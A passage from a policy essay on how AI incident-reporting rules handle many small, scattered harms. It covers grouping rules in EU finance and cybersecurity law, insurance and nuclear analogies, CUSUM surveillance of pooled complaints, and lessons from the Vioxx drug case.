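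Third, legal thresholds are often hard to apply. "Serious harm to a person's health" has no measurable meaning for a developer. SB 53 sets two clear numerical thresholds, but a data breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both. One suggested middle course is DORA, the EU's rules on digital failures in finance, whose thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients and losses above €100,000. Lower thresholds help only if the unit being rated is large enough. After a month, one bank in the example has 240 overcharged customers and $72,000 in losses, which is below both of those DORA thresholds.

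Finally, the rules are written for events with a beginning and an end, but some harms continue at a low level across a large population, with no clear start or end. Such a harm will either trigger a rule permanently or never trigger it. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring these harms and requiring action when they exceed a tolerance fixed in advance.

They trace all these gaps to three interdependent layers: the data somebody holds, the definitions of incidents and harms, and the triggers. Even a well-designed trigger fails if nobody has the data it needs. With 2% of harms reported, each organization in the example hears of about one every six days, so a trigger that uses only its complaint file would reveal little.

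### Level 3 in several categories

The two cumulative cases, the Grok images and the distressed chatbot users, both ended as escalations. But Gomez and colleagues give severity ratings for the Grok case that are hard to reconcile. In their results, neither case reaches level 4 in any single category under the scale's quantified descriptions, though both score level 3 in several. Later they write that one image might score 2 or 3 while the millions of images together reach 4 to 5. The difference matters because, under their rule, an incident that is not on the immediate list needs at least level 4 to pass the severity test.

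The two passages probably use different standards. The category scores follow the written descriptions, while the figure of 4 to 5 looks like a judgment of the whole pattern, closer to that of the regulators, who treated the harm as severe. The grouping criterion lets an assessor rate all the images together, but the team says the scale has no way to combine categories. An assessor who followed the descriptions strictly would stop at level 3. Because the harm crosses borders, the result would presumably be an alert. The criterion on irreversible damage could change that, but the team attributes the escalations to severity.

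The assessors' judgment, not grouping alone, brought these cases over the threshold, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. In the invented scale, the category rule could hide at most one level, and these two cases were one level short.

A plan could adopt a conversion rule, such as counting level 3 in three categories as level 4. This would be easy to apply, but it could count the same harm several times. One sexualized image may violate a person's privacy, dignity and civil rights, so it would get a higher rating on a scale that lists these as separate categories than on one that combines them.

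### What richer severity data can mend

To choose such a conversion sensibly, an analyst would need incidents rated in many categories, which the MIT AI Incident Tracker has. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) used a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. Each incident has 30 ratings from 0 to 5, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of ten categories, including physical, financial, privacy, civil rights and environmental harm. An analyst could find the incidents that score 3 in several categories and count how many would move up under a proposed conversion.

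These data don't solve the problem, because each row is still one incident. The export names alleged developers and deployers, so an analyst could sort the rows by company, but one company may supply many models and versions. A $300 fee is also unlikely to be recorded in a public database.

Summaries of such ratings can even improve while the total harm grows. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents, or 78%, are rated 1, and only 10 are rated 5. Suppose the database somehow received the 3,000 extra harms that the faulty update caused in one day, each rated 1. The share at level 1 would rise to 93%, and incidents would look milder on average.

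Giudici and colleagues avoid treating ranks as amounts. They count the incidents at each level and use a version of the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, to measure how unevenly the incidents are spread. Environmental harm has the highest index, 0.461. The index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating in a category for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Of the ten categories, environmental harm also leans least toward the high levels, so it evidently ranks first because nearly every incident has the same low rating for it. Giudici and colleagues suggest that high values may mark categories for closer examination, but caution that they do not show greater severity, more frequent harm or more people affected. A planner who wants to know the total cannot get it from this index.

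### The case for rating one incident at a time

Despite these gaps, the single-incident rule is quick to apply, because the person who receives a report can usually rate it from the report itself. To rate a group of incidents, that person needs to know what happened at other organizations. Gomez and Machado say that detecting patterns across developers requires shared definitions, compatible data formats and data-sharing agreements, and little of that can be arranged within SB 53's 24-hour deadline.

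A threshold for a single event is also easier to test. Officials can check afterwards whether one event injured more than 50 people, and a company can prepare for that check. The stress test supports this, since the criteria worked best on sudden and severe incidents.

The strongest argument for rating incidents one at a time is that a single-incident rating is hard to inflate. Before the faulty update, the model in the example caused 1,000 harms a day, with losses of $300,000. If officials could add up losses without limit, the total would pass $1 billion after about nine years even if nothing unusual happened. Every popular product would eventually qualify as a catastrophe. Anyone who wanted an emergency declared could widen the group of incidents or lengthen the period until the total was large enough.

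But even when a rating is hard to inflate, it can be easy to keep too low. A developer can truthfully describe one fault as thousands of small errors at 500 organizations, and no single report will contradict that description. Gomez and colleagues observe that for most types of AI incident, developers have nearly all the early evidence and the least incentive to report it.

A plan can still rate incidents one at a time when first sorting reports, because speed matters then and most incidents are unrelated. It then needs to rate groups of incidents, with fixed limits on which ones belong together and over what period. Without those limits, officials could inflate the total by grouping unrelated incidents as easily as a company can now reduce it by splitting up related ones.

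## Rules that count several small incidents as one large one

A grouping rule sets out when assessors must treat several incidents as one. It specifies how the incidents must be linked, the period in which they must occur, the threshold their total must reach, and who adds them up. In the invented example, the link could be the faulty update, the period six months, and the threshold a sum of money. Each bank and clinic, the developer, or a government office could add up the incidents.

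EU law already has two rules for grouping small incidents, one for finance and one for digital services. Both cover computer failures and cyberattacks in general and leave each company to add up its own incidents.

### The European rules for finance and digital services

DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires financial firms to report major computer incidents to their supervisors. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) classifies an incident as major if it affects a critical service and passes at least two thresholds from a list. The list includes the thresholds for clients (100,000) and costs (€100,000) mentioned earlier, a duration of more than 24 hours, and effects in two or more EU countries. A malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses qualifies without a second threshold.

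Under Article 8(2), incidents that are not major individually count as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, share the same apparent root cause, and together meet the ordinary criteria. Firms must check for such series every month. Microenterprises and some other firms, mostly small ones, are exempt.

NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity directive. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 applies it to digital companies such as cloud providers, online marketplaces and social networks. Its Article 4, which Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) reproduces, also requires at least two incidents within six months and the same apparent root cause. Under DORA, the incidents together can pass any combination of thresholds that would make a single incident major, but under NIS2 only their total financial loss counts. Article 3 of the regulation sets the limit at €500,000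 or 5% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower.

Because both rules use the word "apparent", a company can group two incidents before it has proved what caused them. DORA's article requires the "same" apparent root cause, but the recital that explains it refers to a "similar" one. A bank whose assistant misquotes fees in March and repayment dates in May might group the two incidents under the recital's wording but not under the article's.

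Probably neither rule covers wrong answers from an AI model. DORA defines an incident as an event, or a series of linked events, that compromises the security of network and information systems, and an assistant that quotes the wrong fee may be running exactly as the bank installed it. A lawyer could argue that a false entry in a customer's account damages the integrity of the bank's data, but the regulation describes that kind of damage as a "non-authorised modification", and the bank did authorize its assistant to make entries. The calculations below assume that the rules apply, to test their design.

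### How the finance rule changed in drafting

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities drafted the DORA rule and put it out for consultation in June 2023. Their *CP Draft RTS on classification of ICT incidents* (2023) justifies grouping incidents on the grounds that the law's definition of an incident already includes "a series of linked events", and that recurring minor incidents can be a sign that a firm manages its computer risks badly.

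| Part of the rule | Draft, 2023 | Adopted text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Same apparent root cause, with similar nature and impact | Same apparent root cause |
| Window | Three months back from the latest incident | Six months |
| Test on the total | Two primary thresholds, or three thresholds with at least one primary | Critical service affected, plus two other thresholds or a malicious intrusion |
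| Who adds | Every firm | Every firm except the smallest, monthly |

The adopted text has a narrower test than the draft and covers fewer firms. In the draft, an effect on a critical service was one of three primary criteria, and a series of incidents could qualify without it. The adopted text requires that effect and doubles the threshold for affected clients from 50,000 to 100,000. The main reason was the burden on firms. According to the recitals, the thresholds should not impose a disproportionate reporting burden on smaller firms.

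The ESAs had discussed that burden in their consultation. Firms would need systems or staff to track minor incidents, and supervisors might receive too many reports. The ESAs judged that the benefits outweighed both problems. They also expected little extra work, because DORA already obliges firms to log and classify all their incidents.

In other respects the rule became wider. The ESAs had noted that clearing houses, trading venues and some other institutions have few incidents and might need a window of up to 12 months to catch a series. The Commission adopted a six-month window for all institutions. It also dropped the requirement that incidents be similar in nature and impact. One faulty update to a shared model might lead a bank's assistant to overcharge one customer and reject another's loan application. Those errors have the same cause but quite different effects, so the draft rule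 would probably have counted them separately.

### What the technology industry objected to

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, argued that NIS2's grouping rule would lead to overreporting. Its response to the draft regulation, *Optimising NIS2 risk management and reporting compliance* (2024), asked that a series count as significant only if it also met at least one of the criteria for a single significant incident. The final regulation partly does this by requiring the series to meet the criterion for financial loss.

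Another objection was that companies may need several days or weeks to find the root cause of an incident, and doing this for every minor incident would leave fewer people available for serious ones. DIGITALEUROPE added that the directive deals with the results of incidents, not their causes, so a rule based on the cause does not fit it.

The practical part of this objection is strong, since nobody would spend a week investigating a single $300 error. But the argument from results is weak, because the combined result of a series is visible only after someone groups the incidents, and a shared cause is the obvious reason to group them. Without some link between incidents, a company would have to add up all of them or none.

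The association proposed a different rule, which would apply when four incidents in six months each affect more than 5% of a company's contract customers for at least ten consecutive minutes. This would work for brief outages, which hit many customers at once, but it would never capture the faulty update, which produces an error in 1 of every 5,000 outputs and so affects very few customers in any ten minutes.

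DIGITALEUROPE also criticized financial loss as a measure because a company's loss often doesn't reflect how an incident affected customers and is hard to calculate early on. Yet financial loss is the only measure that the final NIS2 rule adds up across incidents.

### The loss limit applied to the invented example

Suppose the NIS2 rule covered all 500 organizations in the example and one euro equaled one dollar. Each organization has a turnover of at least $10 million, so the €500,000 limit applies rather than the 5% limit. The faulty update causes 3,000 extra harms a day, or six at each organization. An organization that refunds every customer loses $1,800 a day, or $327,600 over 182 days. This is below the limit, so none of the organizations has to report anything, even though together they lose about $164 million.

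Counting the harms the model caused before the update would not change the result. Each organization would then have eight harms a day and lose $436,800 in six months, which is still too little.

The number of organizations that share the model largely decides whether anyone reports. If a fault costs *D* a day in total and falls evenly on *N* organizations, the loss that each one counts over a window of *W* days is

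Loss per organization = D × W / N

In the example, D is $900,000 and W is 182. With 327 organizations, each would lose slightly more than €500,000 and all would have to report. With 328, each would lose slightly less than that and none would have to report. The total harm is the same, so a fault becomes less likely to trigger the rule as more organizations share the model. In the worst case, 500 organizations could each lose just under the limit every six months, and almost €250 million would go unreported each time.

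The window sets a minimum speed as well. A steady loss of less than about €2,750 a day never adds up to €500,000 within 182 days, however many years it continues. (This assumes that only incidents inside the window count toward the total. The DORA draft was explicit on this point, but the adopted wording of both rules is less clear.)

These figures also assume that the organization bears the loss, since both rules count only its own losses. A wrong fee therefore counts only once the bank refunds it. If customers report 2% of harms and the bank refunds only those, it pays back about 22 customers in six months, roughly $6,600 in total. The other 1,070 customers have lost about $321,000, which does not appear in the bank's calculation.

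DORA's wider set of thresholds would work better here. A bank that refunded everyone would pass the €100,000 threshold after 56 days, long after the fault had passed the 24-hour threshold. Because that meets two thresholds and banking is a critical service, the bank would have to report a major incident. Even a bank that refunded only 22 customers might have to report one, because repeated complaints from different clients also count as a threshold. But someone at the bank would have to recognize that 22 complaints, spread over half a year among all its other complaints, had one cause.

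### Who does the adding

A grouping rule that each organization applies to its own records cannot add up harm across organizations. Lowering the reporting limit helps only a little. To make every organization in the example report under NIS2, the limit would have to fall below $327,600, and if the model had 1,000 deployers, the harm at each would again be too small to report.

DORA comes close to a solution when a supplier causes the incident. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025), a supplier that handles incident reports for several financial firms may file one joint report about a fault in its own service. The supplier is well placed to add up the harm because it deals with all the affected firms. But every firm in the report must already have classified the incident as major. If 100 banks each have a minor incident, the supplier cannot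 file a joint report, however large their combined losses.

Even then, the firms must all be in one EU country and under the same authority, and that authority must have agreed to joint reports. The largest banks, trading venues and clearing houses always report individually. If a shared model failed at banks in ten countries, the failure would therefore require at least ten reports, and someone would still have to combine them.

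A developer that sells access to its model as a cloud service might come under the NIS2 regulation, and could then group all the errors from one update. But it would count only its own loss, which could be close to zero unless deployers claimed compensation. Measuring the harm to the public would require changing both whose losses count and who adds them up.

The industry's worry about overreporting applies here too, though less than it might seem, because a regulator could add up the errors without a full report on each $300 one. It could ask every organization for its monthly number of confirmed errors, broken down by AI model. In the example, the regulator would receive 500 numbers a month.

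### Other ways to group incidents

US federal officials have more freedom to group incidents. Presidential Policy Directive 41, issued in 2016, counts a "group of related cyber incidents" as a significant cyber incident if together they are likely to cause demonstrable harm to, among other things, the economy, public confidence, or public health and safety. The definition sets no time window or minimum number of incidents and doesn't limit the group to one organization, so officials could combine related intrusions at a hundred companies that had each noticed only one.

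The drawback of this freedom is that the clause doesn't define "related," so two officials with the same reports could reasonably disagree about whether they were looking at one significant incident or a hundred minor ones. A company that wanted to avoid attention could argue that the incidents were minor and separate, and the clause wouldn't settle the dispute.

The EU AI Act defines a "widespread infringement" partly by the number of member states involved. It is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms their collective interests in one of two ways. Either the harm reaches at least two member states other than the one where the breach began or where the responsible company is based, or the breach has common features and the same operator commits it at the same time in at least three member states. For a high-risk AI system, a widespread infringement shortens the reporting deadline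 from fifteen days to two.

This definition doesn't require the incidents to reach a total, so it avoids the problem of adding them up, which defeats the NIS2 rule. But it only covers breaches of the law, and an error by a well-run system may not be one. It is also unclear who commits the breach. If 500 deployers each wrongly refuse a benefit, there are 500 operators, so the incidents cannot qualify under the route that requires a single operator. The same harms may qualify if the breach is the developer's release of a faulty system, because there is then only one operator.

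Another approach raises a failure's rating because of its cause, without adding up harm. Nuclear regulators do this with INES, a scale from 1 to 7 for communicating the seriousness of nuclear and radiological events. Each level is about ten times worse than the one below. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) lists common cause failures among the additional factors that assessors must consider after giving an event at a working reactor a basic rating. Some events, such as an orderly automatic shutdown, normally rate 0, but only if none of these factors applies.

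The manual shows the reasoning most clearly in its example of diesel generators, which supply a reactor's safety systems when outside power fails. If one diesel fails a test while the others work, the event rates 0. If the operator discovers that all the diesels have been unavailable for a month, the event would probably rate 3, even though outside power never failed and nobody was harmed. Assessors rate the safety function that the diesels provide together, so one fault that disables them all rates much higher than unrelated faults that disable each of them on different days.

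An AI severity scale could use the same idea. An assessor who found that an error came from a shared model and could occur in every product built on it would raise the rating without waiting for reports from elsewhere. But the nuclear rating measures lost protection, and the increase is too small to represent the total harm. On a scale with tenfold steps, one level up represents ten times the harm, while the total harm from the faulty update over six months is 546,000 times that of a single error. If most AI products run on a few models, almost any error could also occur in other products, and assessors could end up raising nearly every rating. To avoid this, they would have to reserve the increase for faults they had good reason to think were present in several products.

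### Event or originating cause

Insurers have argued for decades about when many losses count as one, because large sums depend on the answer. An insurer often buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, that pays only the part of a loss above an agreed amount. If that amount is $500,000, an insurer with 500 claims of $327,600 each recovers nothing when every claim counts as a separate loss. If the contract lets it combine the claims into one loss, it can recover nearly everything, up to any limit in the contract.

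The contract's wording determines which incidents are grouped together. Contracts commonly group losses that arise from one "event" or from one "originating cause". In *Axa v Field* (1996), which concerned claims over negligent underwriting at Lloyd's of London, the House of Lords held that the two phrases have different meanings. Lord Mustill described an event as something that happens "at a particular time, at a particular place, in a particular way". He considered a cause much less restricted and said it could be a continuing state of affairs. He read "originating" as allowing the widest possible search for something that unified the losses.

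The release of the faulty update would be an event in this sense, because the developer released it on a particular day, in a particular form, and all 3,000 extra harms a day could be traced to it. If the developer had instead released five slightly faulty updates in a year because it tested them badly, there would be five events but arguably one originating cause, the poor testing. A plan that used "event" would give five smaller totals, and one that used "originating cause" would give a single large one.

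The better phrase depends on the purpose. An event is easier to prove and harder to interpret broadly, so it suits a rule that forces companies to report or gives officials special powers. An originating cause is better for revealing a company's bad habits. The insurance cases also show why the people drafting a plan should settle its wording before anything goes wrong. Often one party to a reinsurance contract benefits from grouping claims and the other doesn't, and which party benefits can change with the size of the claims and the limits in the contract. The same would be true of a developer and a regulator.

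### Technical, capability and contextual causes

The fourth criterion in the escalation flowchart by Gomez and colleagues groups incidents that share a root cause. It draws on DORA and follows a cybersecurity practice in which analysts use MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' methods, to link minor observations to one serious campaign.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish technical, capability and contextual root causes and give each a different time window. The faulty update would be a technical cause because it is a defect in the system. A capability cause would be something the model can do that people misuse, such as producing realistic images of a real person. A contextual cause would lie in the circumstances of use, such as isolated people coming to depend on a chatbot for company.

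It makes sense for the windows to differ. A technical fault begins when the developer releases it and ends when the developer repairs it, so an investigator can often use those dates as the window. A capability lasts as long as the model is available. A contextual cause may have no beginning or end, so any window for it has to be a convention, like the accounting year.

The criterion would be easier to apply within one developer's data than across several developers, who would have to share suitably anonymized records. Gomez and colleagues point out that even shared records would miss some patterns. Investigators connected the Russian influence campaigns among the ten test incidents through national intelligence work, journalism and independent audits, and no AI company's records would have been enough. For a faulty shared model, the equivalent outside evidence is mostly in the deployers'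 complaint files.

Another difficulty is that the flowchart has assessors decide whether AI caused an incident before they decide whether the incident belongs to a group. The stress test found that an assessor often cannot determine the cause of a single harm. With a group of thousands, an analyst can compare the number of errors before and after an update. Grouping incidents provisionally and then testing what caused the group would therefore make the cause easier to determine.

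A rule that links each incident to earlier ones can also group incidents that have unrelated causes. Suppose one bank's error came from both the faulty update and poor checking by its staff. A second bank's error came only from the update, and a third bank, which uses a different model, made an error only because of poor checking. The second and third errors share no cause with each other, but each shares one with the first. If the assessor adds every incident that shares a cause with any member of the group, all three are counted together, and so is any later incident caused by poor checking. An assessor can avoid this by naming one cause first and then counting only the incidents it explains.

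### How broad a contextual cause can become

The same cause can be described narrowly or broadly. The wrong fees in the example came from a faulty update, but it is also true that they came from a shared model's errors, from the use of AI in customer service, and from organizations relying on AI without checking its answers. To see why the choice of description matters, suppose that nine other models of about the same size each cause 1,000 minor harms a day, also costing $300 each, and that nothing unusual happens to them.

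| Cause that defines the group | Harms a day | Loss in six months | Loss if the update had never happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty update | 3,000 | $164 million | None |
| Errors of the shared model | 4,000 | $218 million | $55 million |
| Errors of all ten models | 13,000 | $710 million | $546 million |
| Too much reliance on AI | No fixed number | No fixed amount | No fixed amount |

Each broader description of the cause gives a larger total, but that total is a weaker measure of the fault. The update quadruples the six-month loss from the shared model's errors. It makes the loss from all ten models' errors only 1.3 times as large, and that loss would have passed a $500 million threshold without the update. The group at the bottom of the table includes almost every incident in which someone trusted a wrong answer. At least two such incidents occur in any six-month period, so a rule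 that grouped by this cause would always apply.

A rule can keep a contextual cause from being too broad by requiring the assessor to name some AI incidents that the cause excludes. "Too much reliance on AI" excludes very few. "Chatbots that encourage delusions in users who already have them" excludes wrong fees, rejected benefit claims and most other errors. The assessor also has to be able to tell from a typical report whether a new incident belongs. A complaint about a bank charge may show which company's assistant the customer used, but it won't show whether the bank relied on the assistant too much.

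A stricter test would group incidents only if one party could stop most of the harm with one remedy. Incidents caused by the faulty update would count as a group because the developer can restore the older version, but errors made by all ten models would not, because no single repair would fix them all. The test is useful for deciding when to direct an order at a particular company, but requiring it for grouping would exclude some of the harms that contextual causes are meant to capture. For example, the distressed chatbot users in the stress test used products from more than one company, so no single developer could have helped them all.

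For a broad cause of this kind, the total is a poor trigger. Gomez and colleagues argue that the useful signal in continuing harms is an abnormal change in their rate, severity or distribution. In the ten-model group, this would be the rise from 10,000 harms a day to 13,000, which an assessor can recognize only by knowing that 10,000 was normal.

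## Noticing a rise in minor harms

In the invented example, people report 2% of harms, so the faulty update raises reports from 20 to 80 a day. Anyone who saw that total would notice the increase. But the reports go to 500 organizations, and each sees only a change from one report every 25 days to about one every six days.

Public health agencies often have to detect a rise in cases from incomplete and scattered reports, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods. An analyst counts the reports, estimates the baseline, and divides by exposure, which is how much people use the system (for example, the number of outputs a day). The analyst then tests whether the rate has changed, with a limit on how often the test may raise a false alarm.

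### What a count of reports contains

A daily count of reports is the product of three numbers:

Reports = exposure × harm rate × share of harms reported

Before the update, the count is 20 million × 1/20,000 × 2%, or 20. A change in any of the three numbers can raise it to 80.

| What changed | Outputs a day | Harm rate | Share reported | Reports a day | Harms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 20 million | 1 in 5,000 | 2% | 80 | 4,000 |
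| Four times as much use | 80 million | 1 in 20,000 | 2% | 80 | 4,000 |
| News story prompts complaints | 20 million | 1 in 20,000 | 8% | 80 | 1,000 |

Dividing the number of reports by the number of outputs shows whether reports rose because use grew. The rate stays at the baseline of one report per million outputs when use grows, but rises to four after either the update or the news story. To tell those two apart, the analyst needs other evidence about why people are complaining.

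The analyst can also use the baseline rate to estimate how many reports to expect on a particular day. If people use the products less on Sundays and the model produces 12 million outputs, 12 reports would be normal and 20 would be high.

The accuracy of a baseline depends on the number of reports used to estimate it. If reports arrive independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average. Over 60 days the 500 organizations together expect 1,200 reports, give or take 35, which fixes the baseline to within about 3%. One organization expects 2.4 reports in the same period and has a 9% chance of receiving none. It would need almost seven years to collect the 100 reports that give an estimate good to about 10%, while all 500 together would need five days.

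### How much pooling helps

With 20 reports a day, the standard deviation is 4.5, so a jump of 60 is about 13 standard deviations. At one organization the average is 0.04 a day and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the jump of 0.12 is only 0.6 standard deviations. In general, if the baseline is *b* reports a day and the update multiplies it by *R*, then

Jump in standard deviations = (R − 1)√b

Pooling the reports of *N* similar organizations multiplies b by N, and so multiplies the jump by √N. With 500 organizations, the jump is about 22 times as large.

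After the update, an organization's chance of receiving a report on a given day rises from about 4% to 15%. Most days still bring no report, just as before, so no test applied to one day at one organization can reliably detect the change.

### Adding up evidence over time

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, combines many days, so that a small daily excess eventually counts. Engineers developed it to monitor factory processes, and health researchers later applied it to disease outbreaks and drug side effects. The analyst first chooses the size of rise to look for, here R = 4, and keeps a running score. With *x* reports on a given day,

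Change in score = x ln R − (R − 1)b

The score never falls below zero, and the test raises an alarm when the score reaches a set limit. At one organization, each report adds 1.39 to the score and each day subtracts 0.12. Before the update, the subtractions outweigh the additions on average, so the score is usually near zero. After the update, it rises by an average of 0.10 a day.

A limit of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms. One organization would take about 68 days to detect the faulty update, which is 6.9 divided by the average daily rise. In the pooled data, each report still adds 1.39, but each day subtracts 60. A day with 80 reports adds a net 51, so the test raises the alarm after one day.

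These figures assume that reports are independent and arrive on the day of the harm, that use is steady, and that the analyst knows the baseline and has guessed the size of the rise correctly. The limit is also cautious, because at one organization it would actually produce a false alarm only about once in 24,000 days. A lower limit that produced a false alarm every 1,000 days would detect the update in about 33 days. Across all 500 organizations, the faulty update costs people an extra $30 million in 33 days and $61 million in 68 days, compared with $0.9 million in one day.

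Some organizations would notice earlier by chance. Six reports within 11 days would reach the cautious limit, and about five of the 500 organizations would have had that many by the eleventh day. Each would probably treat its alarm as a local oddity. A central office that collected only these alarms, and no complaints, would normally expect one about every seven weeks, so five in 11 days would already be suspicious.

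Smaller rises are much harder to detect. If the update raised the harm rate by 10%, pooled reports would go from 20 to 22 a day. A CUSUM tuned to a 10% rise would take about 71 days to detect it, even with data from all 500 organizations, and one tuned to a fourfold rise would almost never detect it. A 10% error in the usage figures would produce the same apparent rise.

An analyst who watches many series at once also gets more false alarms. Five sectors with ten types of complaint make 50 series, and if each gives one false alarm in 1,000 days, the office gets one every 20 days. To keep the overall rate at one in 1,000 days, the analyst can raise the limit on each series from 6.9 to 10.8, the logarithm of 50,000. Detection then takes a little over 50% longer. This added delay is modest for watching 50 series, and far shorter than the delay from not pooling at all.

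### Vioxx

The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, is the best-known case of a widely used product that made a common injury somewhat more frequent. More than 80 million people took it between May 1999 and September 2004. It raised the risk of heart attack, which many older patients would have suffered anyway. A doctor with one such patient was therefore very unlikely to connect the heart attack to the drug and file a report, as *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) points out.

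Clinical trials rather than reports exposed the danger of Vioxx. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks in the manufacturer's VIGOR trial, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial was submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in June 2000. Researchers at first attributed the gap to naproxen protecting the heart. Vioxx's label carried a warning from April 2002, and the company withdrew the drug in September 2004 after a trial against a placebo showed the same danger.

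That last trial showed the risk after 18 months of treatment. But a pooled analysis of trials, summarized in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, found that the risk did not depend significantly on how long a trial lasted, contrary to the claim that it appeared only after 18 months. If so, the harm could have been found almost from the start.

Brownstein and colleagues tested whether hospital records would have revealed the harm from Vioxx. They applied a CUSUM to monthly heart-attack admissions at two Boston hospitals, with 1997 and 1998 as the baseline and a limit that allowed one false alarm in 50 months. The first alarm came in January 2000, eight months after Vioxx went on sale, when admissions were 9.3% above the expected rate. A second began in November 2000 and lasted 48 months, ending one month after the drug was withdrawn. While the drug was on the market, the admission rate was 18.5%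 higher than when it was not.

The first alarm may have been false. At a rate of one false alarm every 50 months, a test that began in January 1999 had roughly a one in four chance of raising one by the following January, even if the drug had been harmless. The alarm that lasted four years is much stronger evidence, and it began 18 months after the launch. A related painkiller, celecoxib (Celebrex), was also on sale throughout the same period. The team chose to track heart attacks knowing what later trials had found, whereas an office in 2000 would have had to watch hundreds of diagnoses without knowing which one mattered.

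Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data*, searched British doctors' records in two ways for harm from rofecoxib (Vioxx). The first method compared Vioxx users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not. The second compared each patient's use of the drug shortly before the event with their earlier use. The second method gave a signal two years after the launch and the first after three, more than two years before the drug left the market. One method estimated an 18% higher risk and the other 83%, so early records could have shown that something was wrong but not how bad it was.

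Estimates of the damage vary even more. *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, which the FDA scientist gave to the US Senate, estimates nearly 28,000 excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States based on his own study, and 88,000 to 139,000 based on the risks from the company's trials. *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* (Mayor, 2005) reports a published estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious heart disease. Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest 1.3 million extra events worldwide, but they apply one trial's excess to all 80 million users, including those who took the drug only briefly.

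Hospital records helped investigators because they list each heart attack under a standard diagnosis code, whether or not anybody suspects a drug. A wrong answer from a bank's assistant has no such code, so the count in the example depends on customers noticing the mistake and complaining.

### Can public incident databases fill the gap?

AI's closest equivalent to a common record is a set of public databases that collect press reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether one of them, the AI Incident Database, could support the kind of surveillance health agencies do. They corrected its counts for reporting delay, exposure and media attention where they had data, then tried to place each type of incident in one of six phases. The phases run from no evidence of harm through rapid expansion to a stable level, with or without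 effective controls.

Self-driving cars gave them a way to check the results, because companies that test such cars in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. The team compared 75 incidents from the database with those reports. The monthly numbers had a correlation of 0.123. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would give 9.7%. This corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. (The paper gives the shared period as 85 months, although the dates it states span only 74.)

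This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to track minor harms through press reports. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, and none in more than half of the months. Part of the mismatch may arise because the database, unlike the official series, included incidents outside California and Tesla cars under human supervision. But with so few entries, the database could hardly have followed the official series even if both had covered the same cars.

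Official mileage figures show why it helps to know exposure as well as the number of incidents. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat, while the number per million miles fell slightly. The fall could have been due to chance, but without the mileage figures nobody could have tested whether each car had become safer.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics should inform experts instead of replacing them. They read the incident reports themselves and identified when Waymo began operating in California, when its rival Cruise did, and when Cruise stopped. Two of these dates matched important changes in the official series. This is weaker support than an independent panel would give, because the team had the official record too. The method also relied on knowing which companies had cars on the road, and an outsider usually doesn't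 know which organizations run a particular AI model.

For deepfakes, which have no official record, the team used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as a rough measure of exposure, and Google searches as a measure of media attention. The adjusted incident counts showed a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The date stayed the same when the team varied its assumptions, but a project's popularity on GitHub is a very indirect measure of how often people use it to deceive someone.

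### More harmful or more used

A second proposal keeps harm and exposure apart from the beginning. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, start from a precise question, such as how many conversations of a certain kind go wrong in a year. The analyst estimates the total harm and the exposure in two periods, and then compares their growth. The result is one of these labels:

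- **Escalating:** harm per use is rising and exposure is steady or rising.
- **Mitigating:** exposure is rising and harm per use is steady or falling.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling and harm per use is steady or rising.
- **Receding:** harm per use is falling and exposure is steady or falling.
- **Unclassifiable:** the data cannot support an answer.

Their main case concerns American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that chatbots encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. All conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Total harm grew by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so the harmful share of conversations fell from about 60% to 33%. Allowing for uncertainty, the framework gives a 58.6% probability that the case is Mitigating,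 31.6% that it is Unclassifiable and 9.8% that it is Escalating.

Those numbers rely heavily on OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT, which the team extended to every other chatbot. The public databases would have been little help. After the team removed duplicates and general commentary from the OECD's database, it contained one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The databases mostly record physical harm and the resulting lawsuits, while the estimate counts bad replies, but the gap still shows how few failures of this kind reach the press.

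The label "Mitigating" can mislead planners. In the table above, if use of an unchanged model quadrupled, the trend would count as Mitigating even though four times as many people were being harmed each day. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the label does not show the absolute scale of harm and that analysts should always read it alongside the estimates.

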